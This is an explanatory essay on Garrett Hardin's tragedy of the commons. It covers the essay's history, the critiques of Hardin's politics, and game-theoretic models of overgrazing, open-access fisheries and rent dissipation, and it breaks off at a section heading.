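# Hardin's tragedy of the commons: overuse as a game, and the debate over private property, state control and self-government

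## Hardin's essay and the terms needed to follow the argument

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who share a resource open to everyone will overuse it, even when they can all foresee the damage, because each of them keeps the whole gain from their own use and bears only a small part of the harm. The American biologist Garrett Hardin named the argument in a 1968 essay in the journal *Science* and illustrated it with herders on a pasture. Economists, lawyers and environmentalists have since applied it to fisheries, forests, groundwater, radio frequencies and the air. Many of them concluded that a shared resource needs either private owners or government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, disagreed and spent much of her career documenting groups of users who had made their own rules.

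Human population had been Hardin's subject for decades. The historian Locher (2013), in *Cold War Pastures*, traces this interest to Hardin's training. He studied zoology at Chicago in the 1930s, when ecologists were very interested in the S curve, a supposed law that any population grows freely at first and then levels off as it meets the limits of its surroundings. For his doctorate at Stanford, he studied growth, competition and equilibrium in single-celled organisms. In 1946 he left the laboratory for a teaching post at Santa Barbara, where he wrote and campaigned for the rest of his career.

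Hardin had already been applying results from biology to economics. In 1960 he published a paper on competitive exclusion, the principle that two species living in the same place in exactly the same way cannot coexist for long. He added that unrestrained business competition must likewise end with a single winner. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote to *Science* that this was a mistake, because the principle might imply that one type of firm replaces another, but it does not imply monopoly.

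### A problem with no technical solution

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) begins with the nuclear arms race. Two scientists, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, had written that the race was giving the great powers more military power but less security, and that this dilemma had "no technical solution". Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in values or morals. He used tick-tack-toe as an example of a problem without one, since nobody can win against an opponent who understands the game. A player could hit the opponent over the head or falsify the record, but that would mean abandoning the game.

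Hardin counted population among the problems with no technical solution. He thought most people who worried about it hoped that new strains of wheat or farming the seas would spare them from giving anything up. He answered that a finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually fall to zero, and the question is at what number. Jeremy Bentham's goal of "the greatest good for the greatest number" could not settle this, he argued, because nobody can maximise two quantities at once. Hardin's biological reason was that a person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day merely to stay alive, and everything beyond that, from labour to music, takes more. The largest possible population would therefore have little energy for anything but survival, so the best population must be smaller.

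If Adam Smith's invisible hand worked for births, parents who each decided for themselves would together bring humanity to its best population size, and governments could leave the matter alone. Hardin used the pasture as a counterexample to this claim about family size, which is easy to miss for readers who know only the pasture example. MacLellan (2015), in *The Tragedy of Limitless Growth*, even argues that shared property was not Hardin's main target. The order of the essay supports that reading, though Hardin also wrote of the national parks that "we must soon cease to treat the parks as commons".

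### The pasture

"Picture a pasture open to all," Hardin wrote. Each herdsman keeps as many cattle on it as he can. This may do no harm for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. The trouble starts when society becomes stable.

Each herdsman now asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He will get all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. The extra animal also overgrazes the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part of it is "only a fraction of −1". If ten herdsmen share the damage equally, he gains about 1 and loses 0.1, so he adds the animal. The same reasoning leads him to add another, "and another", and every other herdsman reasons the same way. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin concluded. He took his sense of the word tragedy from the philosopher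 Alfred North Whitehead, who saw its essence less in unhappiness than in "the remorseless working of things".

Retellings tend to add a motive that Hardin left out. In Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), each herdsman adds cattle because he knows the others will. Hardin's herdsman would add an animal even if he were certain that all his neighbours would hold back, because his net gain would still be +0.9. This matters in practice because reassurance might stop a herder who overgrazes out of fear, but it would not stop Hardin's.

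Hardin's arithmetic also does not show that the herders lose much as a group. The owner of an extra animal gains nearly 1 and a loss of 1 is spread over everybody, so the net effect on the group is roughly zero. For a tragedy, the total damage has to be larger than the gain. Hardin presumably meant that it is once the pasture is full, but he did not write this down. He also gave no reason why the sum should be the same for the thousandth animal as for the first.

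Hardin moved from the pasture to other cases. One Christmas, the town of Leominster, Massachusetts, made downtown parking free just when spaces were scarcest. Yosemite has only one valley, and visitors were wearing away what they came for. Hardin listed ways to limit use of the national parks (sale to private owners, an auction, a test of merit, a lottery, a queue), called them all objectionable, and said that the public had to choose one or lose the parks.

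Pollution reverses the process, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner discharges his waste because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up. Hardin thought that private property protects pastures and farmland well enough, but nobody can easily fence air or flowing water, so he wanted coercive laws or taxes to control pollution. He even held that private property makes pollution worse, because a man whose land runs to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing why he has no right to muddy it.

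Hardin then extended the argument to having children. Birds that lay too many eggs raise fewer young, so their numbers correct themselves. He wrote that if human families lived only on their own resources, and the children of "improvident parents" starved, the public would have no interest in how many children anyone had. In a welfare state, others help to feed those children, so everyone shares the cost of each birth. The analogy with the pasture is weaker than he suggested, because the herdsman gains by selling his cow, but Hardin gave no figure for what a parent gains from another child. He wrote instead of families, religions, races or classes that might adopt "overbreeding" as a policy to strengthen themselves.

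Hardin also ruled out persuasion, using an argument from Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. If a government appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children, those who listen will have fewer than those who ignore it, and after enough generations most people will descend from those who ignored it. The argument holds only if children tend to take after their parents in this respect, whether through genes or upbringing. Hardin instead recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

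### What others had already seen

Little of Hardin's argument about the pasture was new. Aristotle had observed that people take the least care of what the greatest number of them hold in common, but he offered this as a remark about human nature and didn't explain it in terms of gains and losses.

Hardin credited the account of the overused commons to William Forster Lloyd. He called Lloyd "a mathematical amateur", though Lloyd held the chair of political economy at Oxford when he published his *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833. Lloyd wanted to know why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted", a phrase Hardin quoted years later in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. If a farmer adds cattle to his own fully stocked field, they eat what his other cattle would have eaten, and he gains nothing. If he adds them to a common, they take food from everybody's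 cattle in proportion to the size of each herd, so his own lose only a little.

Lloyd and Hardin agree up to this point. But Lloyd added that a common also has a "point of saturation", beyond which no prudent person will add to the stock, though the herd is larger by then than it would be in an enclosed field. His common ends up crowded and bare, with thin cows, and stays that way. This is overuse, meaning use beyond the level that would give the users the largest total return. Hardin made the stronger claim that the common is ruined, meaning that the resource itself collapses, but he didn't show how this follows from Lloyd's reasoning.

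In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon had published a formal analysis of the same problem for sea fisheries, working out the costs and returns of fishing. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, note that Hardin did not mention it. They judge that Hardin's analysis was "relatively trivial given already available economic tools" and that his contribution was a catchphrase. This seems a fair verdict on the economics, but the catchphrase spread widely. *Science* sold out of hundreds of reprints within weeks, and more than 100 anthologies included the essay. In a 2019 study of 275 American instructors in environmental science and sustainability, three-quarters still considered the tragedy a fundamental dilemma of sharing resources.

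### Births, immigration and aid

Hardin believed that the state should limit by law how many children people have. One of the essay's headings is "Freedom to breed is intolerable". He denied that families alone have the right to decide their size, as the United Nations had affirmed. Locher reports that Hardin had already argued in his 1950 biology textbook that intelligence is hereditary and that the least able had the most children, and had supported the sterilisation of the "feeble minded". He campaigned for abortion rights from 1963, a decade before *Roe v. Wade*, and helped women travel to Mexico for abortions. According to Distillations, his focus throughout was on reducing population growth.

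In 1974 Hardin compared rich countries to a lifeboat with fifty people aboard and room for ten more, and poor countries to a hundred swimmers in the sea around it. He opposed food aid, and called a proposed world food bank "a commons in disguise" because he thought poor countries that could draw on it would not learn to limit their population growth. He wanted immigration restricted, said that "a multiethnic society is insanity", and in the 1990s signed a public statement on intelligence that discussed average differences in IQ between racial groups. In 2023 his university, the University of California, Santa Barbara, called his nativist and eugenicist views "morally repugnant and ethically reprehensible" and said the 1968 essay had promoted an ideological agenda.

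Critics disagree about how much Hardin's politics count against his argument. Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons* calls him a racist and a nativist but grants that his politics "should not automatically condemn" the idea, and rejects it because he got the facts about real commons wrong. It exaggerates when it says that he dwells "at length" on the benefits of letting children starve, since he gives the subject one conditional sentence, though an ugly one. Science for the People's *Making Metaphors into Models* is harsher, charging that the model itself lent scientific authority to beliefs rooted in racism and colonialism. Economists generally used the pasture example and left out the rest of the essay, without defending any of it. Frischmann and colleagues found that, over time, economists came to cite Hardin alongside property-rights theorists, and his call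 for compulsory limits on births disappeared from their discussions.

Hardin's pasture argument holds without his views on race and heredity. None of its steps depends on them, and Lloyd and Gordon reached similar results without any such programme in mind. The passage on births does depend on his convictions, because it takes as premises that some groups outbreed others on purpose and that conscience dies out. A reader may also suspect that Hardin's politics shaped the pasture example. His herdsmen never speak to one another, and among people who cannot talk, coercion from above will look like the only solution.

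### Players, payoffs and a tank of hot water

Later writers restated the pasture example in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a simple game, Ana and Ben share a flat with one tank of hot water. Every morning each of them takes a short or a long shower without knowing what the other will do. A long shower gives the person taking it 3 extra points of comfort. It also leaves the tank cool for the rest of the day, a loss of 4 points that they share equally, 2 each. A day with two short showers is worth 4 points to each.

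| | Ben: short | Ben: long |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: short** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 2, Ben 5 |
| **Ana: long** | Ana 5, Ben 2 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Ana and Ben are the players. A strategy is a plan of action open to a player, here a short or a long shower. The numbers in the table are payoffs, which measure how much a player likes each result, all things considered. If Ana minded leaving Ben with cold water, her payoffs would be different.

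If Ben takes a short shower, Ana gets 5 from a long one and 4 from a short one. If Ben takes a long shower, she gets 3 from a long one and 2 from a short one. The long shower is better for her whatever Ben does, which makes it her dominant strategy, and by the same reasoning it is Ben's. Hardin's herdsman is in the same position when he adds an animal without considering what his neighbours do.

So both take long showers and get 3 each. This is a Nash equilibrium (after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Ana would drop from 3 to 2 if she alone took a short shower, and so would Ben. Yet both would prefer the top left corner, where each gets 4, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the players' dominant strategies lead to a result they all like less than mutual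 restraint.

If Ana and Ben agree to take short showers and Ben breaks the agreement, he gets a payoff of 5, partly because he uses the hot water that Ana saved. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint or effort without contributing any. Ben would also be free-riding if Ana alone bled the pipes.

The tank is a common-pool resource because it has two features. First, it is difficult or expensive to keep a user out, since the pipes run to both bathrooms and a separate boiler would cost more than ending the quarrel is worth. Second, what one user takes is no longer available to the other. Street lighting has only the first feature, because one pedestrian's use of the light leaves just as much for the next. Economists call it a public good. A loaf of bread has only the second, because the baker can easily refuse to hand it over.

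This definition does not depend on who owns the resource. Whether the landlord, Ana, or both of them own the tank, the water runs out at the same rate. Frischmann and colleagues criticize Hardin for confusing the resource with the terms of its use by calling both a "commons". In "a pasture open to all", the pasture is a resource and "open to all" is a rule about who may graze animals there. If the villagers closed the pasture to outsiders, the grass eaten by one family's cows would still be unavailable to another family's cows.

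## Why each herder adds too many animals: the game and its equilibrium

Hardin assigns a gain of nearly 1 to the owner of an extra animal and a loss of 1 to all the herdsmen together, but these numbers alone do not make a tragedy. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does total damage D, which n herders share equally, the owner's net gain is 1 − D/n and the group's is 1 − D. Adding the animal therefore benefits the owner but harms the group when D is between 1 and n.

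So the owner gains when D is less than n, and the group loses when D is greater than 1. A tragedy needs both, so D must be between 1 and n. Taken literally, Hardin's figures make D exactly 1, and the group only breaks even.

Outside this range there is no conflict between the owner and the group. If D is 0.5, as it might be on a half-empty pasture, the animal does more good than harm and everyone should want it there. If D is 12 and there are ten herders, the owner's own share of the damage is 1.2, so even a selfish herder won't add the animal. The range widens as the group grows. With two herders, the conflict arises only if D is between 1 and 2, but with a hundred, an animal that does 99 times as much harm as good still benefits its owner.

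In *The Commons Dilemma Game* (1973), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example in which D does fall inside the range. Ten people each graze one 1,000 lb bull on a common pasture, and an eleventh bull would bring every animal down to 900 lb. Whoever adds it then owns two bulls weighing 1,800 lb together, a gain of 800 lb. The other nine owners lose 900 lb between them, so the group is 100 lb worse off. The new bull adds 900 lb but takes 1,000 lb off the other ten, which makes D about 1.1.

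Owners who reason this way would stop adding bulls before they lost everything, contrary to Dawes's further claim that everyone would end up with nothing. Suppose each further bull takes another 100 lb off every animal, so that twenty bulls would weigh nothing. When there are eighteen, each weighs 200 lb. An owner with one bull who adds another would then have two bulls of 100 lb, which is no gain, and an owner with two would lose by adding a third. The herd stops growing at about eighteen because each owner takes into account the damage to their own bulls. The pasture then carries 3,600 lb of cattle, down from 10,000, so the owners have lost nearly two-thirds of what they had.

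Dawes also turned the story into a game for any number of players, in which each act of overuse does the same damage. In one example, ten players receive $20 each. Any of them can take an extra $100, but each time someone does, the group pays a fine of $120, split ten ways. Taking the money leaves a player $88 better off whatever the others do, but if all ten take it, they all end up with nothing. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, reduced such cases to two principles. The gain goes to the person who takes it, and a loss larger than the gain is spread over the whole group. Dawes also proved that the game is equivalent to one in which every player plays a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of the others.

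### Two herders

The best-known formal version of Hardin's pasture is a two-player game that Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, called the Hardin herder game. Ostrom used L for the number of animals the meadow can feed well for a season. A herder who cooperates grazes L/2 animals. A herder who defects grazes as many as seems privately profitable, which is more than L/2. The payoffs are units of profit.

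| | Herder 2: half of L | Herder 2: as many as pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1: half of L** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **Herder 1: as many as pay** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If herder 2 cooperates by holding back, herder 1 gets 11 from defecting and 10 from cooperating. If herder 2 defects, herder 1 gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. Defecting is the dominant strategy for both herders, so each gets 0, the third-best of the four possible payoffs.

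In this game, a herder who defects gains only 1 unit, while the other loses 11. These amounts are the same whether or not the other defects too. The payoffs match those of a game in which the extra animals are worth 12 units to their owner and do 22 units of damage, split equally between the two herders. D is then about 1.8, near the top of the range for two players.

Ostrom assumed that the herders choose independently and cannot make a binding contract. She thought such models were useful, but dangerous when people base policy on them as metaphors. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change the rules because they are in jail, but herders may be able to.

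Another, more technical limitation is that the game gives each herder only two options, while real herders choose how many animals to graze. When they can choose any number, the decision no longer looks quite like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Any number of herders

Let X be the total number of animals on the pasture and x the number belonging to one herder. An animal with the pasture to itself would sell for a. Each animal on the pasture eats grass that the others would have eaten, and so lowers the sale value of every animal by b. Keeping an animal costs c. A herder therefore earns

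x(a − bX − c)

and all the herders together earn X(a − bX − c). This total is the rent of the pasture, meaning the value of what people take from it minus the cost of taking it.

Take the group's point of view first. One more animal brings in a − bX − c. It also takes b off each of the X animals already there, a loss of bX. The animal is worth adding until the two are equal, so the herd that gives the largest joint return is

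X = (a − c)/2b.

A single herder adding the same animal receives the same a − bX − c, but subtracts only the damage to animals in the herder's own herd, which is bx. The herder stops when a − bX − c equals bx. The first of these amounts is the same for everybody, so in equilibrium the second must be too, and all n herds are the same size. Putting X/n in place of x gives

X = n(a − c)/(n + 1)b.

This is a Nash equilibrium because no herder can earn more by changing only their own herd. With two or more herders, the total herd at this equilibrium is always larger than the joint optimum.

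Each herder ignores b(X − x), the loss of value to other people's animals. The course notes *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* make the same point without assuming that value falls in a straight line. They write the return from another goat as the average product of a goat, minus the loss on the herder's own goats, minus the goat's cost. A herder with all the goats would count the whole loss, and a herder with half of them counts half. If the average product did not fall as the herd grew, nobody's goats would harm anybody else's and there would be no overuse. The notes credit the approach to the economist Steven Cheung, who published it in 1970, and to Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal's 1979 book on exhaustible resources.

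One more animal is worth a − bX − c and does damage bX. D, the ratio used to test Hardin's numbers, is the damage divided by the worth, so it rises as the herd grows. It equals 1 at the joint optimum and n at the equilibrium. Between these two sizes, the herders keep adding animals even though each one harms the group. Hardin's own figures, with D at 1, describe a herd that has just reached its best size, where one more animal does no net harm yet.

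The same algebra describes firms that each decide how much to produce when the price falls as total output rises. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of competition in 1838. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* solve it for any number of firms and point out its mathematical similarity to the commons. When firms produce more than is best for them jointly, customers benefit from a lower price. Overgrazing has no such benefit, because the animals are thin and the value the herders lose goes to nobody else.

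### Eight herders and a pasture

Suppose an animal alone on the pasture would sell for $23, each animal on the pasture takes 25 cents off the value of all of them, and keeping one costs $5. There are eight herders and no newcomers, except in the last row of the table, where anyone may bring in animals. Ostrom and two colleagues used these figures in laboratory experiments with groups of eight.

| | Total herd | Profit per animal | Rent | D |
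|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint optimum** | 36 | $9 | $324 | 1 |
| **Equilibrium of eight herders** | 64 | $2 | $128 | 8 |
| **Open access** | 72 | $0 | $0 | no limit |

At the optimum, each herder keeps 4.5 animals and earns $40.50 (half an animal can represent one that grazes for half the season). In the equilibrium, each keeps 8 animals and earns $16, so the group gets 39.5 per cent of the rent it could have had.

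No herder can earn more by changing only their own herd. A herder with eight animals earns $16. With nine animals, each would earn $1.75, and with seven, each would earn $2.25. Either change would reduce the herder's total to $15.75.

The first few animals added beyond the optimum of 36 do very little damage to the group. The first earns its owner $8.75, but it lowers the value of the owner's other animals by about $1.10 and of everybody else's by almost $7.90. The owner is more than $7 better off and the group is 25 cents worse off. The next animal costs the group 75 cents and the one after that $1.25. When the herd reaches 64, the total loss is $196. A village could be well on its way to 64 animals before anyone saw much wrong with the pasture as a whole.

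This is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because no herd size is best whatever the others do. If the other seven herders each keep 4.5 animals, the most profitable herd for the eighth is 20.25, which earns about $103 instead of the $40.50 from also keeping 4.5. If the others keep 8 each, the best herd is 8. A herder does best by cutting back half an animal for every animal the others add, whereas Hardin's herdsman adds one animal however his neighbours behave.

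That makes one person's restraint nearly useless. Suppose a herder in the equilibrium goes back to 4.5 animals out of conscience. The grass improves slightly, the other seven each increase their herds from 8 animals to about 8.4, and the total falls only from 64 to 63.6. The neighbours' extra animals replace seven-eighths of those the conscientious herder removed. That herder's income drops to about $9.50, and each neighbour's rises to nearly $18.

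Two US government biologists described this in a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon, quoted in a footnote to the economist Jonathan Karpoff's *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (2021). Of a canner who wanted to protect the streams, they wrote, "Whatever he spares for spawning purposes, his competitors will thankfully accept". In the model, however, each herder decides only once, so there is no next season in which neighbours could respond to greed or reward restraint.

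### How the loss grows with the number of herders

If the equilibrium rent is divided by the largest possible rent, the prices and costs cancel out and only the number of herders remains. The share that survives is

4n/(n + 1)².

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* derives the same ratio from a simpler version of the game, in which use is free and each player chooses what fraction of a resource to use.

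| Herders | Total herd | Share of the possible rent that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 57.6 | 64% |
| 8 | 64 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 68.6 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 3.9% |

A single herder bears all the damage from overgrazing and so keeps the best number of animals. Two herders together keep a third too many. Two goat farmers overstock by the same proportion in *Solution to Problem Set 2*, a worked exercise from a 2022 university course. The two herders still get almost nine-tenths of the maximum rent, because near the optimum the extra animals make up for most of the loss in value per animal. In Ostrom's game, two herders lose all the rent when both defect. Her payoffs show the structure of the problem clearly, but they exaggerate how much two neighbours are likely to lose if they can adjust their herds one animal at a time.

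Herders add most of the extra animals while the group is still small. The first eight herders bring the herd to 64, and the next ninety-two add only about seven more, but the rent keeps falling towards zero. A large group would therefore gain much more than a small one from limiting its use, and each member has less reason to do it alone.

The exact percentages assume that value falls in a straight line and that all herders are alike. If value fell slowly at first and then steeply, the percentages would differ, but the ordering does not depend on the straight line. *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* shows that two herders on any pasture with steadily diminishing returns keep more animals than the joint optimum and fewer than would arrive under open access.

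### Gordon's fishermen and the vanishing rent

Open access means that anyone may use the resource and no rule limits how much they take. The number of herders is then not fixed at eight, and someone has a reason to bring another animal as long as animals make a profit. The herd grows until the profit per animal, a − bX − c, is zero, which gives X = (a − c)/b, or 72 animals on the example pasture. Each animal sells for $5 and costs $5 to keep, so the herders make no profit from the pasture even though its grass still feeds 72 animals.

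Hiroaki Hayakawa objects that a single equilibrium with a fixed number of herders leaves out the entry of new herders, which eventually produces the tragedy. In the example, eight herders earn $16 each, but if a ninth arrives and all of them adjust, each earns $12.96. Suppose it costs a newcomer $1 to settle in. New herders keep coming until there are 35 of them, with 70 animals between them and an income of exactly $1 each. The pasture then yields $35 of rent, but the herders have spent $35 getting in. When competition among users uses up the value a resource could have given them, economists call it the dissipation of rent.

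H. Scott Gordon worked this out for fisheries after surveying those of Prince Edward Island for a Canadian government board in the summer of 1951. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023) reconstructed how he did it from his papers and letters in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. Landings, especially of lobster, had not risen in years despite far more traps and fishermen, and the fishermen were poor. Gordon concluded that a man deciding whether to start fishing looks at what the average fisherman brings home. Newcomers therefore keep arriving until the average catch is worth no more than it costs to get, which leaves no rent.

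Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea was a sign that the sea yielded no rent. He thought this explained why fishermen are not wealthy even though the sea is rich. Gordon's "common property" means open access, since anybody could fish. A fisherman has no reason to leave a fish to grow, because someone else will probably catch it first.

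In Gordon's equations, the stock of fish falls as the catch rises, and the catch per day is proportional to the stock. Suppose that the first day's fishing on an untouched stock brings in four times what it costs. The fleet that earns the most rent leaves half of the untouched stock in the sea. Under open access, the fleet fishes three times as many days but catches only 50% more fish. It leaves a quarter of the untouched stock, and its catch just pays for the boats, gear and labour. Consumers get more fish, but each extra fish costs more to catch than it is worth.

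Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) describe the users in models of this kind as ignoring the costs they impose on one another and looking only at average returns. That description fits a pasture with very many users. On the example pasture, each of the eight herders owns an eighth of the animals and takes an eighth of the damage into account, so they stop at 64 animals rather than 72. *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* reconciles the two cases by treating open access as the limit in which the number of users grows without end and each user's share of the damage shrinks to zero.

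Karpoff qualifies Gordon's picture in two ways. First, some rent survives if herders' costs differ, because those with lower costs still make a profit when the last newcomer makes none. Second, herders can waste the rent even when the number of animals is limited. If the village holds the herd at 36 but lets anyone graze anywhere, herders will get up earlier and earlier to reach the best grass first, and that effort reduces the $324 rent.

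The Danish economist Jens Warming had come to Gordon's conclusion in 1911 by means of numerical examples, and few people noticed.

### "Without limit" and "ruin"

According to Hardin, the commons forces every herdsman to keep enlarging his herd "without limit", and ruin follows. In *The Control of Resources* (1982), Dasgupta quoted this passage and wrote that it would be hard to find another "of comparable length and fame" with as many errors.

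Dasgupta's first complaint was that animals cost money. A herder has to buy or raise them, watch them and keep them through the winter, and will not add one that brings in less than it costs. The model represents this cost as c. Even under open access, the herd on the example pasture stops growing at 72 animals. Hardin's reasoning leaves out both this cost and the falling value of the animals.

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* illustrates how much the cost of using the resource matters. When use costs nothing, the game has one equilibrium in which the players leave part of the resource unused, and others in which they overrun it completely and everyone gets nothing. Once the resource is overrun, no player has a reason to cut back, because doing so alone would not restore anything and would save nothing. Even a small cost of use removes these equilibria, since a player who gets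 nothing would then do better to stop.

Dasgupta also objected to the word "ruin". He agreed that herders who cannot make a binding agreement will ignore the harm they do to one another and keep too many animals. But he wrote that freedom in the commons "may ruin none", because whether too many animals destroy the pasture depends, among other things, on the price of beef or milk compared with the cost of rearing cattle.

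In the example, if keeping an animal cost $14 instead of $5, open access would bring only 36 animals onto the pasture, the same number the herders would jointly choose at $5. The grass would be in the same condition as on that well-run pasture, but this would still be overuse, because the best herd at a cost of $14 is 18. If the price of cattle doubled and the cost stayed at $5, open access would bring in 82 animals, close to the 92 at which they would be too starved to be worth anything.

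These calculations cover a single season, so they cannot show whether a pasture will collapse over many. That depends on whether the grass grows back. If the example pasture can recover each year from grazing by up to 70 animals, the eight herders with their 64 will stay poor indefinitely but will not ruin it, while the 72 animals of open access will wear it away. If it can recover from only 50, both herds will wear it away. As the grass thins, the animals lose value and some herders will sell up, which eases the pressure. This may happen early enough for the pasture to settle into a poor state, like the bare commons and puny cattle that Lloyd saw in England, or too late to prevent collapse.

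Hardin's story makes most sense as one about such a pasture over many years, even though his arithmetic covers a single animal. Karpoff lists the North Atlantic cod, the Alaska king crab and the Peruvian anchovy among fisheries that crashed from overfishing. But predicting a crash requires knowing the price, the cost and the rate of regrowth, and Hardin gave none of them. The incentives he described are enough to predict overuse wherever users ignore the damage they do to one another. The herders in the example can lose three-fifths of their income, or all of it, while the grass keeps growing.

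## When restraint can be an equilibrium

In Ostrom's two-herder game, a herder whose neighbour holds back earns 11 by overusing the meadow and 10 by holding back too, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. If the lone overuser earned 9 and every other payoff stayed the same, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium, because neither herder could gain by overusing the meadow while the other held back.

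The herders might still end up overusing the meadow. A herder whose neighbour overuses it gets 0 from overusing it too and −1 from holding back, so mutual overuse is also an equilibrium. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is best if the others show it and overuse is best if they do not.

| One herder's payoff | Both hold back | Overuses alone | Holds back alone | Both overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
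| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| **Assurance game** | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | 10 | 11 | −1 | −2 |

In the assurance game, a herder's best choice depends on how much they trust the neighbour to hold back. If the neighbour holds back with probability p, holding back brings 10p − (1 − p) on average and overusing brings 9p, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If a herder who held back alone lost 11 instead of 1, restraint would be better only if p were above about 92%.

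Something has to take those 2 units away from the lone overuser. A fine of 2 would do this, but if it applied to every overuser, it would also lower the payoff from mutual overuse to −2. Holding back would then be the dominant strategy, and trust would not matter. Shame fits the assurance game better, because a neighbour who is also overgrazing cannot credibly complain.

Some resources come close to an assurance game even without custom. One crew that fishes with dynamite can wreck the ground for everybody, so the others protect nothing by refraining. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a text on shared resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives this example and adds that protecting breeding grounds raises the same problem. If ten crews share a bay and each is 90% likely to refrain, any one crew has only a 39% chance that all nine others will refrain.

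In the game of chicken, shown in the last row of the table, mutual overuse is the worst result for both herders. A herder who expects the neighbour to overuse loses 1 by holding back and 2 by overusing too, so he holds back. A herder who expects restraint overuses. The game has two equilibria in which each herder makes a definite choice, and in both, one herder holds back while the other overuses and profits from that restraint. Each would like to commit to overuse first, perhaps by buying the extra cattle where the neighbour can see.

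Upkeep can also be a game of chicken. The course slides *Solutions to the Problem of Free Access* use this model when a user would gain from maintaining or improving the resource even if nobody else helped. A herder who needs the well will mend the pump alone if he has to, but would rather wait for a neighbour to do it.

The same pasture can yield either a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, depending partly on which two herd sizes the analyst compares. Suppose the example pasture has only two herders. They do best jointly with 18 animals each, which earns them $162 apiece. If the only alternative is 24 animals, a herder who chooses it alone earns $180 and leaves the other with $135, while two who choose it earn $144 each. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the alternative is 30, a lone overuser again earns $180, but the restrained neighbour gets $108 and two overusers get only $90 each,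 so the game is chicken. No alternative herd size produces an assurance game on this pasture, because the best reply to a neighbour with 18 animals is always 27.

### Runge's case against the prisoner's dilemma

The agricultural economist Carlisle Ford Runge thought the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma was a mistake from the start. *Institutions and Common Property Externalities* (Runge 1981) begins with the costs that herders impose on one another. Economists call these costs separable if the neighbours' cattle add a fixed sum to a herder's costs and leave the cost of his own next animal unchanged. The herder then has a dominant strategy. Dawes's game with the $120 fine has separable costs, since each player who takes the money costs everybody $12, whatever the others do. On a real pasture costs are not separable, because the neighbours' cattle make a herder's next cow worth less.

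Runge concluded that the herders have no dominant strategy and that their main difficulty is uncertainty about each other. He modelled their choice on a couple who would rather go out together than apart, and who both prefer the ballet to the dog races. Herders will limit their animals if they expect the others to, and overgraze if they expect the others to overgraze. A custom that settles these expectations is then enough to sustain restraint. "To follow a cooperative agreement is its own reward," Runge wrote, so in principle no outside authority has to enforce it. He allowed that customs never settle expectations perfectly, and that a state agency may have to step in where too much doubt remains.

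The claim about dominance is right, but it does not imply an assurance game. The eight herders on the example pasture have no dominant strategy either, yet in their only equilibrium they keep too many animals. FAO finds the same for two fishermen on a lake. In both cases, a user takes more when the others hold back, whereas a player in an assurance game would also hold back.

Runge rejected this kind of equilibrium, arguing that herders cannot sensibly treat their neighbours' herds as fixed if they expect the neighbours to react. But when all the herders decide once and simultaneously, they have nothing to react to, and in equilibrium each guesses the others' choices correctly. The payoffs in Runge's assurance game are also odd for a pasture, because a player who defects alone does worse than one who defects along with the others. That ranking fits someone who goes to the dog races without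 their partner, but a herder who overgrazes alone has more grass than one who overgrazes alongside everyone else.

So Runge assumed the preference for joint restraint, which doesn't follow from the facts of grazing. His better evidence was historical. Shared pastures had lasted for centuries in Europe, which is hard to explain with a game whose only outcome is overuse. Shame, rules with penalties, or the prospect of meeting again next year could each explain it, and Runge later leaned towards rules. In *The Innovation of Rules and the Structure of Incentives in Open Access*, he argued that the way out of open access is for a minimum coalition of users to be prepared to observe restrictions.

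Ostrom also made the simpler objection that herders, unlike the prisoners in the dilemma, can bargain over the rules. This is true and important, but talk alone doesn't change the payoffs. If two herders in Ostrom's game agree to use half the meadow each, either one still gets 11 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, and 10 if both keep it.

Talk could do more in an assurance game, where a herder would want to keep a promise to hold back if the neighbour believed it. Even there, the promise is weak evidence that he will hold back. A herder who secretly plans to overuse would make the same promise, because he gets 9 if the neighbour holds back and 0 otherwise. People often do better than this reasoning predicts. In *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of the game theory, Faysse (2005) reports that face-to-face discussion improves results in experiments even when it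 isn't binding. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the bargaining has to produce something that alters the payoffs, such as a penalty, or the herders need a reason to care about next year.

### Meeting again next season

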